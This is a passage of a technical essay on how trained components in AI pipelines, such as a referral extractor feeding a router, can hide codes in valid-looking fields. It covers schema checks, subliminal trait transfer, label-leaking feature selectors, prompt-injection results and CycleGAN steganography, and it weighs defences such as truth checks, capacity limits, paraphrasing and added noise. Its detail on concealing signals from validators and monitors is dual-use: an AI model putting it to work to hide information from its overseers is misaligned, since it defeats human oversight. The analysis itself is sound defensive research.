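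A schema sometimes rejects a faithful message. One of Verma's rules required identifiers to begin with a letter, and a model that had to name a street address wrote `888_7th_avenue`. The identifier `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but so would many others, and the task did not determine which to use, so the rule created a free choice. A required field also creates a free choice when the source lacks the information. If a letter never makes clear which part of the body is affected, the extractor must still pick one of the 12 body systems, and irrelevant details such as the letterhead can influence its choice. Adding "not stated" as a thirteenth value would fix this.

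### Format, consistency and truth

Validation can include three checks on the referral record. A format check tests whether the urgency is a whole number from 1 to 5. A consistency check tests whether the fields agree, for example whether every record with an urgency of 4 or 5 has a note that mentions an alarming symptom. A truth check tests whether the urgency matches the letter.

Output that follows its schema often contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models source texts, questions and schemas, and compared each value in their answers with a verified one. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. The scoring was strict ("United States" got no credit where the reference answer was "American"), and the researchers turned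 off the models' reasoning where they could, so newer models in normal use should do better. The gap also appears in medical work. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the best configuration of GPT-5.2 had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 80% after schema validation.

Constrained decoding closes only part of this gap. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constrained decoding raised one 8-billion-parameter model's share of validly formatted function calls by 15.5 percentage points, but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. Correctness did not change for two models whose format was already valid. In Chavan's tests, a 1-billion-parameter model under constrained decoding produced an e-mail that had every required field, but its body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." These models made ordinary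 errors and had not been tuned to exploit the schema, but a sender that had been could also produce messages that are valid but wrong.

The three checks also differ in how much choice they leave the sender. Let V be the set of records that pass the format and consistency checks. Replacing free text with V rules out most conceivable messages, but V is the same for every letter because neither check uses the letter. A truth check narrows V to A(S), the records that correctly convey the specified content S. For a letter whose clinical facts support an urgency of 2, V allows all five values, while a truth check that tolerates one point of disagreement between nurses allows only 1, 2 and 3. Within V, only a check that ties the record to its specified content can reduce the sender's choices for a given letter.

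The extractor that wrote 4 for the remote practice's letters would fail a truth check, but one that wrote 3 for that practice and 2 for the others would pass every time. Debole and colleagues note that even highly accurate concept values can carry extra information about the label.

Truth checks are easiest when the value appears in the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a check that searches the original document for each extracted value, first exactly and then approximately, and looks for a nearby label such as "Amount Due:" to confirm its role. A separate step tests whether the fields agree, such as whether the line items on an invoice add up to the subtotal. An urgency of 3 does not appear in a referral letter, so checking it requires a second judgment, by a nurse or by another model that has not been optimized for the outcome metric.

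A consistency check can help when it links a field like this to one that a program can verify. By itself, the rule about alarming symptoms might lead to two false fields instead of one, since an extractor could invent a symptom in the note to get a 4 accepted. If the note must also quote the letter, the invented symptom fails the check, and so does the unsupported 4.

### What a retry loop teaches the sender

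A retry loop returns an error message that identifies the rule the sender broke. In Verma's pipeline, one check on identifiers was not in the prompt, so the models could learn of it only from the error messages. These messages help a sender fix mistakes, but a sender that was trying to conceal something would also learn from them what its overseers check.

The loop also selects among messages even if the sender learns nothing. Suppose that each attempt at a record has a probability f of being false, that true records pass validation with probability a, and that false ones pass with probability b. If the program retries until a record passes, and the attempts are independent, the false share of the accepted records is

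fb / (fb + (1 − f)a)

Suppose 10% of attempted records are false and 90% of those pass, while only 60% of true records pass because accurate notes tend to exceed the 200-character limit. False records then make up about 14% of the records that pass, up from 10% of attempts. Length limits are a realistic cause of such failures. Verma examined 681 outputs that had failed because the model wrapped its JSON in formatting marks. With the marks removed, 52% still failed, mostly because a field was too long.

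In an extreme case, the validation loop forces the model to give a fixed answer. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a clinical system whose schema allows only the value "true" for its safety flags. If a model writes "false", the validator reports an error and the program prompts the model to correct it. Because each flag has only one valid value, the model can't repurpose it to carry other information, but the flag also carries no information about the patient.

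Tuning can use these signals to make lasting changes to a module's behavior. Validation errors would appear in the transcripts and feedback that Agrawal and colleagues' optimizer uses to rewrite a module's instructions. Developers can also reward validity directly. *SO-Bench* (2025) reports reinforcement learning with a reward that combined correct field values with schema compliance. Compliance rose significantly, but the accuracy of the values rose only slightly, which suggests that the format was the easier part of the reward to learn.

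*SpecRL* (2026) addresses a related problem in training models to write formal specifications for programs. An automatic verifier checks each specification, and an empty one, which requires only that "true" be true, always passes, so it can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. The researchers give empty specifications a reward of zero because they expect that a model would otherwise learn to prefer them. A referral extractor could similarly learn to return an empty note, which meets both the type requirement and the length limit. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) observes that a validator's feedback cannot help with failures the validator does not detect.

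### Neural module networks

Typed messages with the wrong content were a problem before language-model agents. Neural module networks, developed from 2016 onward, answer a question by turning it into a small program of learned modules. To test the sentence "All the dogs are black" against an image, `find` locates the dogs, `filter` keeps the black ones, `count` counts each group, and a last module compares the totals. The messages from `find` and `filter` have a strict type, a probability between 0 and 1 for each candidate box in the image, but training usually rewards only the final answer.

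*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) tested whether a network's modules did the jobs their names describe. In one example, the network gave the right answer about black dogs even though `find` had missed a dog that was not black. `find` had taken over the job of `filter`, but its output was still a valid list of probabilities, so a format check would have accepted it.

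To measure this, experts drew the correct boxes for every module in 536 examples. A module's box counted as correct if its probability exceeded 0.5 and it overlapped sufficiently with an expert's box. The researchers then computed precision, the share of the module's boxes that were correct, and recall, the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. They combined the two into an F1 score for each example and averaged these scores. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the candidate boxes were imperfect.

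| Network | Answer accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` with under 300 parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with supervised `find` and `filter` | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with unneeded words also hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate network was the least faithful. Its `count` module had access to the visual features of the boxes, so it could do the earlier modules' work itself and count correctly even if their messages meant little. The simplest `count` module only adds up the probabilities it receives, so it can reach the right total only if those probabilities roughly match the objects. A less capable receiver therefore makes the right answer depend more on the sender following the specification.

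Supervision ties the messages to their content more directly. Subramanian and colleagues trained `find` and `filter` in advance on another dataset in which the correct boxes were known. The last step in the table limits a module's input. When `find` processes "car" in the phrase "red car", its representation of "car" may already contain information about "red", and hiding the other words prevents this. This applies Drexler's point that a component cannot pass on information it does not have.

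Supervision also improved faithfulness in networks that answer questions about text. The measure there was cross-entropy, which falls as a module puts more probability on the correct words. With supervision, it fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing a shortcut module that could answer directly from the text also lowered cross-entropy, from 9.5 to 6.9, but reduced answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

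The best image network reached only about half of the possible score. The measure also counts plain errors, such as small objects that `find` missed, so it does not show how much of the shortfall came from repurposing. But the types were the same in every row of the table, and the differences in score came from the receiver's flexibility, the training labels and the sender's view of the input.

### A trait that passes through plain numbers

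A more recent experiment shows how much can pass even a very strict format filter. Cloud, Le and colleagues released it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it in four steps:

1. A prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
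2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about the animal.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

Nief and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In one setting, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening prompt that the student had seen during training. The effect also depended on how many weights they trained, and it disappeared when they trained all of them.

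Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different random starting weights, and gave a mathematical argument for why shared starting weights would matter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. The teacher's prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal state, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Such a vector helped a model predict numbers from a copy of itself far more reliably than it helped with numbers from another model.

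*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that transfer does not strictly require the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang and colleagues used much smaller models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. They also found transfer when they trained all the weights, so the limit Nief and colleagues observed is not general.

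Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched the teacher's frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. No single draw reveals the trait, so a validator that inspects one message at a time could not have found it. A filter for the trait's own vocabulary would not help either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that preferences for related cities, animals or colors often rose more than the teacher's own preference.

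These experiments show only what a format filter can miss. The students learned to imitate the teachers' numbers, and neither model was optimized for an outcome metric or rewarded for passing on a preference. A router that reads the extractor's records but never trains to imitate them would not acquire the extractor's traits this way.

### What types keep out

Types reliably keep out instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a document and a model obeys it. For example, a referral letter might contain a line telling any computer that reads it to book a same-day appointment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a defence that uses two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model has the tools but never reads the text.

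*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the quarantined model can send the other model only typed values: integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. None of these can spell out a command. In the referral system, the urgency, body system and confidence would qualify, but the note would not.

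The researchers tested three agents. Without typed messages, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time on a shopping agent, 63.0% on a calendar agent and 98.9% on an agent that repairs software. With typed messages, no attacks succeeded. The shopping and calendar agents worked as well as before, but the software agent fixed only 45.0% of bugs, down from 68.3%. The researchers attribute this drop to the loss of the written bug report, which often contains details that the typed fields could not hold.

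The guarantee does not extend to false values, which the researchers excluded from their threat model. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested injections against five models that filled in structured industrial documents such as safety data sheets. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, almost never obeyed an injected order to ignore its instructions, drop information or break the schema. But it complied in 45% of trials when the injection told it to replace a true value with a false one, and GPT-4o complied in every trial. Watson and colleagues suggest such an order looks like an ordinary correction.

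Typed fields can block hidden commands, but they don't prevent repurposing, just as they don't prevent false values. A hidden command works only if the receiver reads it as language, and a number from 1 to 5 can't contain one. A router trained on the outcome can use a repurposed field as long as its value varies with the correct queue, which is possible with any typed field.

### Confidence scores and notes

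The confidence and the note are especially hard to validate in the referral record. No one can check a confidence score against a single letter. Verma's pipeline checked only that the score was within its numerical range and that it agreed with a verbal category the same model had chosen. Schuler's research plan for typed contracts between components, *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, separates properties that a program can check on each message, such as a timestamp, from those that need statistical tests. Calibration needs statistical tests, since it means that about 80% of the records with a confidence near 0.8 should be right.

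A calibration test would catch an extractor that exaggerates, but not one that uses the last digit of its score as a code, such as 0.81 for the routine list and 0.82 for the two-week clinic. If the extractor is right about 81% of the time in both groups, both scores look well calibrated, because reliably distinguishing 81% from 82% takes tens of thousands of records. The hospital could remove this code by rounding the score, or leave the field out if the router does not need it.

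The note is harder to remove because it holds the clinical facts that the other fields leave out. The schema checks only its type and length. If the note had to quote the letter verbatim, a program could check the quotations against the letter, which would rule out invented symptoms. The extractor would still choose which sentences to quote and in what order. In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, a speaker that could only choose among true captions still conveyed information to its listener that people could not see. An extractor could do the same by quoting the patient's age first to signal one queue and the main complaint first to signal another.

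## Limits on how much a message can carry

An extractor that may quote only one sentence from a letter has fewer ways to signal a queue than one that may quote five in any order. Developers can therefore restrict repurposing by limiting the size of messages. If the rules allow N different messages, then

I(M;Y) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ N

so a message can reveal at most log₂ N bits about the right outcome, or about anything else. Surplus information has the same ceiling, because it is at most H(M|S), which never exceeds H(M). The guarantee holds whatever code the modules have learned. An empty message counts as one of the N, since a receiver can learn from silence too.

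| Part of the referral record | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5 | 2.3 |
| Body system | 12 | 3.6 |
| Confidence, in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Note of 200 characters, in ordinary English | | about 200 |
| Note of 200 characters, any keyboard symbols | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 |

The figure for ordinary English assumes one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that a language model's uncertainty about the next token of English text averages 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits. At three or four characters per token, this agrees with Claude Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. This is an average for normal writing, and a sender that has drifted from English can exceed it. The length of the note can itself carry up to 7.7 bits, because there are 201 possible lengths.

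Naming one of four queues takes only 2 bits, so the confidence field alone could identify the queue. Rounding the confidence to five levels leaves 2.3 bits, which is still enough, but rounding it to three leaves only 1.6. With three levels and four equally common queues, a router that reads only this field can route at most three-quarters of the letters correctly. But two records about the same patient would offer nine combinations, enough for all four queues. A limit therefore has to cover everything the receiver can combine, including earlier messages it has stored.

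Rounding also makes a code easier to detect, because the code can no longer be hidden in the last digit. If the only levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a code for the queue would have to use values such as 0.1 for letters that the extractor nearly always reads correctly. A calibration test could reveal the mismatch within a few dozen records.

Many shortcuts need far less than 2 bits, because they only have to supply what the specified content leaves out. If 5% of letters come from the remote practice, indicating whether a letter is one of them takes about 0.3 bits on average, so a single yes-or-no field is enough.

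### Caps, penalties and the information bottleneck

A hard cap makes longer messages impossible, whereas a length penalty still lets the sender use them whenever they improve the outcome metric by more than the penalty.

Suppose a correct queue earns 1 point and each character of the note deducts 0.001. If a 40-character clinical fact changes the router's decision in 2% of cases, including it loses 0.04 points and gains at most 0.02, so training tends to remove it. Training tends to keep a one-character mark for the remote practice, because the mark deducts only 0.001 and might raise the chance of a correct queue by half for that practice's letters. The penalty therefore shortens the note mostly by removing specified content.

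The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, puts the price on information instead of length. With X for the letter, the sender should minimise

I(X;M) − β I(M;Y)

The first term measures how much information the message carries about the letter, and I(M;Y) measures how much it carries about the right queue. The trade-off parameter β sets how many bits about the letter the sender may include for each bit gained about the queue. A message written from the letter alone cannot carry more information about the queue than about the letter, so when β is 1 or less, a constant message that carries no information is optimal. As β rises above 1, the sender should include more of whatever predicts the queue.

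This objective does not include the specified content S. Suppose the letter fully determines the queue and the four queues are equally common. A message that gives only the queue carries 2 bits of information about the letter and 2 bits about the queue, so the objective's value is 2 − 2β. For any β above 1, no message can do better. A faithful report of urgency and body system does worse if it carries any information about the letter beyond the queue. The information bottleneck discards information that is irrelevant to the outcome, but surplus information is, by definition, relevant to the outcome.

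### When a selection encodes the label

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a penalty on message size can favour a code of this kind, and they found such codes in trained models. They studied systems made of two modules. A selector sees the whole input and picks some of its features, such as pixels in an image. A predictor sees only those features, with the others masked, and predicts the label. The selection is meant to show people which parts of the input matter. Joint training maximises the average of

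log q(y | selected features) − λR

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label y, R is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Their lemma covers cases where the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. At the optimum, the selector picks at most one feature, because the choice of feature can itself convey the label. With D features, there are D ways to select one and one way to select none, so the selection can identify up to D + 1 different labels, whatever values the features have. One feature is therefore enough for perfect prediction, and a second would only increase the penalty.

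Suppose a referral letter has ten sentences, and the extractor is allowed to pass on one of them in its original position. It could pass on the first sentence for same-day assessment, the second for the two-week clinic, the third for the routine list and the fourth for written advice. The router would only have to check which position is filled. Every quotation would be genuine, but the sentence might be the patient's address, and a nurse who took it as the reason for the decision would be wrong.

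Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had already described the risk with a toy model of film reviews. The model selects only "very" when a review contains "very good" and only "not" when it contains "not good". The word "good" affects the prediction in both cases, but the selection leaves it out. Camburu proposed running the whole model again on the selected words alone to see whether the prediction changes. Here it does, because "very" by itself gets a neutral score.

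For a different test, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to predict labels from randomly selected features. A random selection reveals nothing about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the features' values. They then gave it the features that each trained selector chose for 10,000 images of handwritten digits.

| Method | Limit on selected pixels | Accuracy of own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
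|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Hard cap | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Penalty | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Penalty | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Penalty | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X and INVASE are earlier methods that train both modules jointly. With a cap of one pixel, L2X's own predictor named the digit 96% of the time because the pixel's position encoded the answer, while the evaluator did little better than guessing among the ten digits. INVASE's lower score is harder to interpret because it tended to select much the same pixels for every digit, which the researchers attribute to poor optimisation.

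The researchers also chose the limits in a way that favoured codes. For each method, they tried several settings and kept the one that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a model that saw the whole image. For L2X, that setting selected a single pixel. A developer who tightened a limit until accuracy began to fall could also end up favouring codes, because a good code keeps accuracy high under a very tight limit.

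The problem also appeared in chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor and 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether the selections gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

A second lemma concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal result might make a heart scan the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal one might make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can show the predictor only the scan or only the X-ray, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. The penalty therefore favours leaving troponin out, even though it matters for every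 patient.

### Removing the code

REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, trains the predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector against that predictor. The predictor never learns what a particular choice of features stands for, so the selector gains nothing by using its choice as a code. BASE-X uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the two modules jointly, so the difference between REAL-X and BASE-X in the table suggests that separate training caused the improvement.

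In simulated data with a feature like troponin, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. REAL-X had small drawbacks. Between 3% and 11% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE, and its prediction accuracy was up to 1.2 percentage points lower.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) argues that REAL-X does not address the underlying problem. The paper proves that a selection carries no hidden information if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the features it reveals. A selector that sees the whole input can violate this condition even if its current predictor ignores the hidden information, and another predictor could learn to use it.

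In one example, a label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a selector chooses which features a predictor sees. The selector shows the first feature when both are 1, the second when exactly one is 1, and neither when both are 0. The predictor can then always determine the sum from which feature is shown, although the value of one feature alone never determines it. Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent such codes by revealing features in steps. At each step, the selector chooses what to reveal next using only the values already revealed, and it cannot hide them again. Because its choices never depend on hidden values, they cannot encode them.

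*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the proof to any number of labels and to numerical outcomes. It considers a "switch" feature, for which only the range of the value matters, such as whether the temperature is above 20°C. An honest selector would always reveal this feature. Another selector could hide it whenever the temperature is above 20°C, and the predictor could learn that a missing value means "above 20°C". The predictions would be just as good and the penalty smaller, so joint training favours hiding the feature.

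The selector can omit the switch feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most common range. In the simulations, the switch feature was negative half the time, so a selector could omit it in 50% of cases without loss. INVASE identified it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the important features in these tests. When the researchers corrected only its omissions of the switch feature, the figure rose to at least 99.8%, so this code accounted for nearly all of its misses. The theorem shows that the code scores better, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

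Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but replace each hidden feature with a random value from its usual range, which makes it harder for the predictor to tell hidden features from revealed ones. Their proof that no information leaks applies to an idealised version, in which each feature is either fully hidden or fully shown and the replacement is consistent with the features shown. The practical version mixes real and random values and draws each replacement independently, so an implausible combination could reveal that a value was replaced. In simulations with correlations of up to 0.9 between features, the practical version still identified the switch feature more than 99.4% of the time.

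An empty note in the referral record could serve as the same kind of code. If developers penalise length, the extractor can save the most characters by leaving the note empty for the largest group of patients that the router needs to recognise. Requiring a note for every letter would prevent this, but the extractor could still use a fixed phrase as the code.

### Conventions under a communication cost

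Modules that exchange ordinary language can also develop a shorthand when training favors shorter messages. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model to describe one of four images to a listener model. Each image came up five times in a game. For each turn, they sampled four descriptions and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that led the listener to the right image over longer or unsuccessful ones.

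In new games with people as listeners, the speaker's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by 16%. The training signal had to reward both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success made its messages 7% longer over a game, and when a speaker was trained only for brevity, a simulated listener performed near chance.

People understood these conventions too, and responded to them faster than to longer descriptions. They may have understood them because only the speaker was learning at this stage, and the listener had already learned from descriptions that people wrote. A listener trained alongside the speaker would have been free to adopt stranger meanings, as the pairs in the translation game did.

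The people had also seen the earlier turns. Vaduguru and colleagues compare the shorthand to telling a visitor to go to a particular building's patio the first time and just "the patio" the next time. An auditor who reads only the later message will not know which patio it means. They also warn that a model trained to be efficient might leave out important information about a product it recommends.

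Models can form conventions without training or a penalty on message length. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs took turns describing ten abstract figures over 50 rounds. Accuracy in pairs of GPT-5 models rose from 56% to 99%, though their messages only shrank from 58 words to 56. Human pairs improved from 81% to 93%, and their messages shrank from 20 words to 6. Mixed pairs of a person and a model reached only about 70%. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short descriptions based on resemblance, its messages became as brief as people's, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs. A brief message in plain English can therefore work better between two copies of a model than between the model and a person.

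A tighter budget can lead agents to abandon English. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents worked together under time budgets of 2,000 or 150 seconds. With the smaller budget, they generally failed without a "postmortem" stage, and most runs failed even with one. The successful runs used a systematic language that the researchers thought most people would struggle to decode without considerable time and context. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) warns that compact symbolic messages may be harder to audit and suggests requiring a readable explanation alongside the final output. Such an explanation would help users, but it would not show what the symbols meant to the receiving module.

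### What the modules need to communicate

If a limit is too tight, the modules cannot do their work. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents playing a game with signals they had invented succeeded 19.84% of the time with two symbols, 76.09% with ten and more than 96% with over 35. Agents given more than 35 symbols still settled on using 31 to 35, perhaps because extra symbols brought no further reward.

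The number of bits a message needs depends on what it describes. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If the types are independent and equally common, each agent should estimate a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. Sharing that estimate is useless, even to many decimal places, but one bit from each agent naming its connector type is enough to determine whether the order matches.

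They define the reporting loss as how much more someone who knows the agents' exact probabilities could learn about the outcome by also seeing their evidence. The loss is one bit in the connector example and zero if the agents' observations are independent once the outcome is known, as with separate sensors monitoring one machine. In a larger version of the order task, combining the probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the product details gave it in all 60. Replacing the facts in a referral record with a single score could likewise shorten the record but lead to a worse decision.

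Letting the receiver ask a question can greatly reduce how much the sender needs to transmit. Suppose one agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. If the first agent must send one message without knowing which entry that is, a reliable answer requires a number of bits proportional to K. If the second agent asks first, the question takes ⌈log₂ K⌉ bits and the answer takes one. For 64 entries, that is seven bits in total.

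With a budget of 64 tokens and tables of 16 or 64 entries, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, while sending entries in a fixed order gave it in 74. This advantage disappeared with a denser encoding, which fit the whole table into the budget. A token limit therefore only loosely limits how much information a message can carry, unless it also restricts how the sender can use the tokens.

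Understanding a dense message can require more computation. One model received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when allowed more reasoning tokens. The agents in this study followed prompts and were not trained on the outcome, so the results show what the tasks required, not how a trained pair would use spare capacity. In the referral system, the router could ask whether the letter mentions chest pain and receive a one-bit answer. Each further yes-or-no question would let the extractor convey another bit.

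### Where to set the limit

A size limit blocks a shortcut if it leaves room for the specified content but not for the shortcut. In the referral record, any limit on total size that leaves room for the clinical facts also lets the extractor send a code for the queue instead, because reporting the urgency and the body system takes up to 5.9 bits, while naming the queue takes 2.

A truth check forces the specified content into the message, so the limit only has to restrict the remaining free choice. Suppose an independent reviewer checks that the stated body system is correct and the urgency is within one point, and the developers remove the confidence and the note. Each letter then has at most three possible urgency values, or about 1.6 bits. That is not enough to distinguish all four queues, but it is enough to mark the remote practice. Blocking that shortcut as well would require accepting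 only one urgency value per letter, and nurses do not agree closely enough to set one.

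## Paraphrasing and added noise

Developers may want to keep the note in the referral record even though it is the easiest place to hide a code. They can put another model, the paraphraser, between the extractor and the router. It reads only the note and rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and the router receives only the new version. Suppose the extractor has come to write "complains of" for patients who belong in the two-week clinic and "reports" for those on the routine list. The paraphraser might write "describes" in both notes, and the router could then no longer use the verb to distinguish the two groups.

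The free choice in a message has two parts. Write G for the meaning of a message M, so that two notes have the same G if they give the same facts in the same order with the same emphasis. Then

H(M|S) = H(G|S) + H(M|G,S)

The first term on the right is the sender's choice of what to say, and the second is its choice of how to word it. An ideal paraphraser writes a message M′ that depends on M only through G, which gives

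I(M′;Y|S) ≤ I(G;Y|S) ≤ H(G|S)

Paraphrasing removes information encoded in a message's wording but preserves information encoded in the choice of facts. Suppose a letter mentions five clinical facts that belong in the note, and the note has room for three. There are ten ways to choose three facts, so the choice can carry 3.3 bits. If the order counts, there are 60 ways, which can carry 5.9 bits. A paraphraser that also shuffles the facts removes the 2.6 bits in the order. The other 3.3 bits survive because a faithful paraphraser may not swap one fact for another, and they are more than the two bits needed to name one of four queues.

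Emphasis can also survive paraphrasing. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, while the intended rule, income above expenses, would have reached 70%. The untrained version of the model did about as well from the same summaries, at 88%, so the tone was not a secret code. A paraphraser told to preserve meaning would presumably preserve the tone too, including in a note that makes every patient from the remote practice sound a little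 worse.

The inequality holds only if the paraphraser works from the message alone. A paraphraser that also reads the letter could check the facts, but it would see the letterhead and could add information that the extractor left out.

### A photograph hidden in a map

Numbers and images can't be paraphrased, but a program can add slight noise to them. The clearest example of hidden content in a trained system comes from images. CycleGAN, a system published in 2017, learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph.

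Training combines two losses. The first comes from discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish generated images from real ones. F does well on this loss if its maps pass for real maps. The second, called the cyclic consistency loss, measures how well each image survives a round trip:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

In the first half of this formula, F is the sender, G is the receiver, and the map is the message. The developers hoped that F would have to draw an accurate map, since G would need one to rebuild the photograph. But a map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so even a perfect map does not contain enough information to rebuild the photograph exactly. The discriminator checks only whether the map looks like a map.

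The reconstructions were still nearly identical to the originals. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed only plain grey there, but G restored every dot. Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast and found a fine texture in regions that had looked empty. A real map did not have this texture.

They confirmed the hidden signal by adding random noise z to the map and measuring how much the reconstruction changed:

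V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which a person would not notice. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over two pixels or more had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the map's visible roads and buildings.

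Both networks had contributed. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, which means that G had learned to respond to fainter signals. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map a fourth image channel where F could store the missing details openly, which is the same remedy as adding a field for the referring practice.

### Training with noise

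Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, turned the noise test into a defence. They added fresh noise to the map at every training step, before the second network read it, so the first half of the round-trip loss became

‖G(F(x) + z) − x‖

With added noise, a faint signal no longer reaches G intact, so F gains little by writing one. The researchers chose the smallest amount of noise at which the reconstruction lost details that a map should not hold, such as the texture of a road. They also tried adding a discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to guess which is which.

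The video game images came with maps that colour each pixel by the type of object it shows. To estimate how much content remained hidden in a generated map, the researchers replaced each of its colours with the nearest colour used in real maps and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. If the map hid nothing, the error would not increase. This increase is listed in the table as the hidden-content gap. Noise sensitivity summarises how much the reconstruction changes in response to noise of various strengths.

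| Images and training | Accuracy of the maps | Hidden-content gap | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game, standard | 22.6% | 27.4 | 447 |
| Video game, with noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 94 |
| Video game, extra discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 213 |
| Aerial photographs, standard | 23.3% | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs, with noise | 24.2% | 12.3 | 222 |
| Aerial photographs, extra discriminator | 24.1% | 7.5 | 235 |

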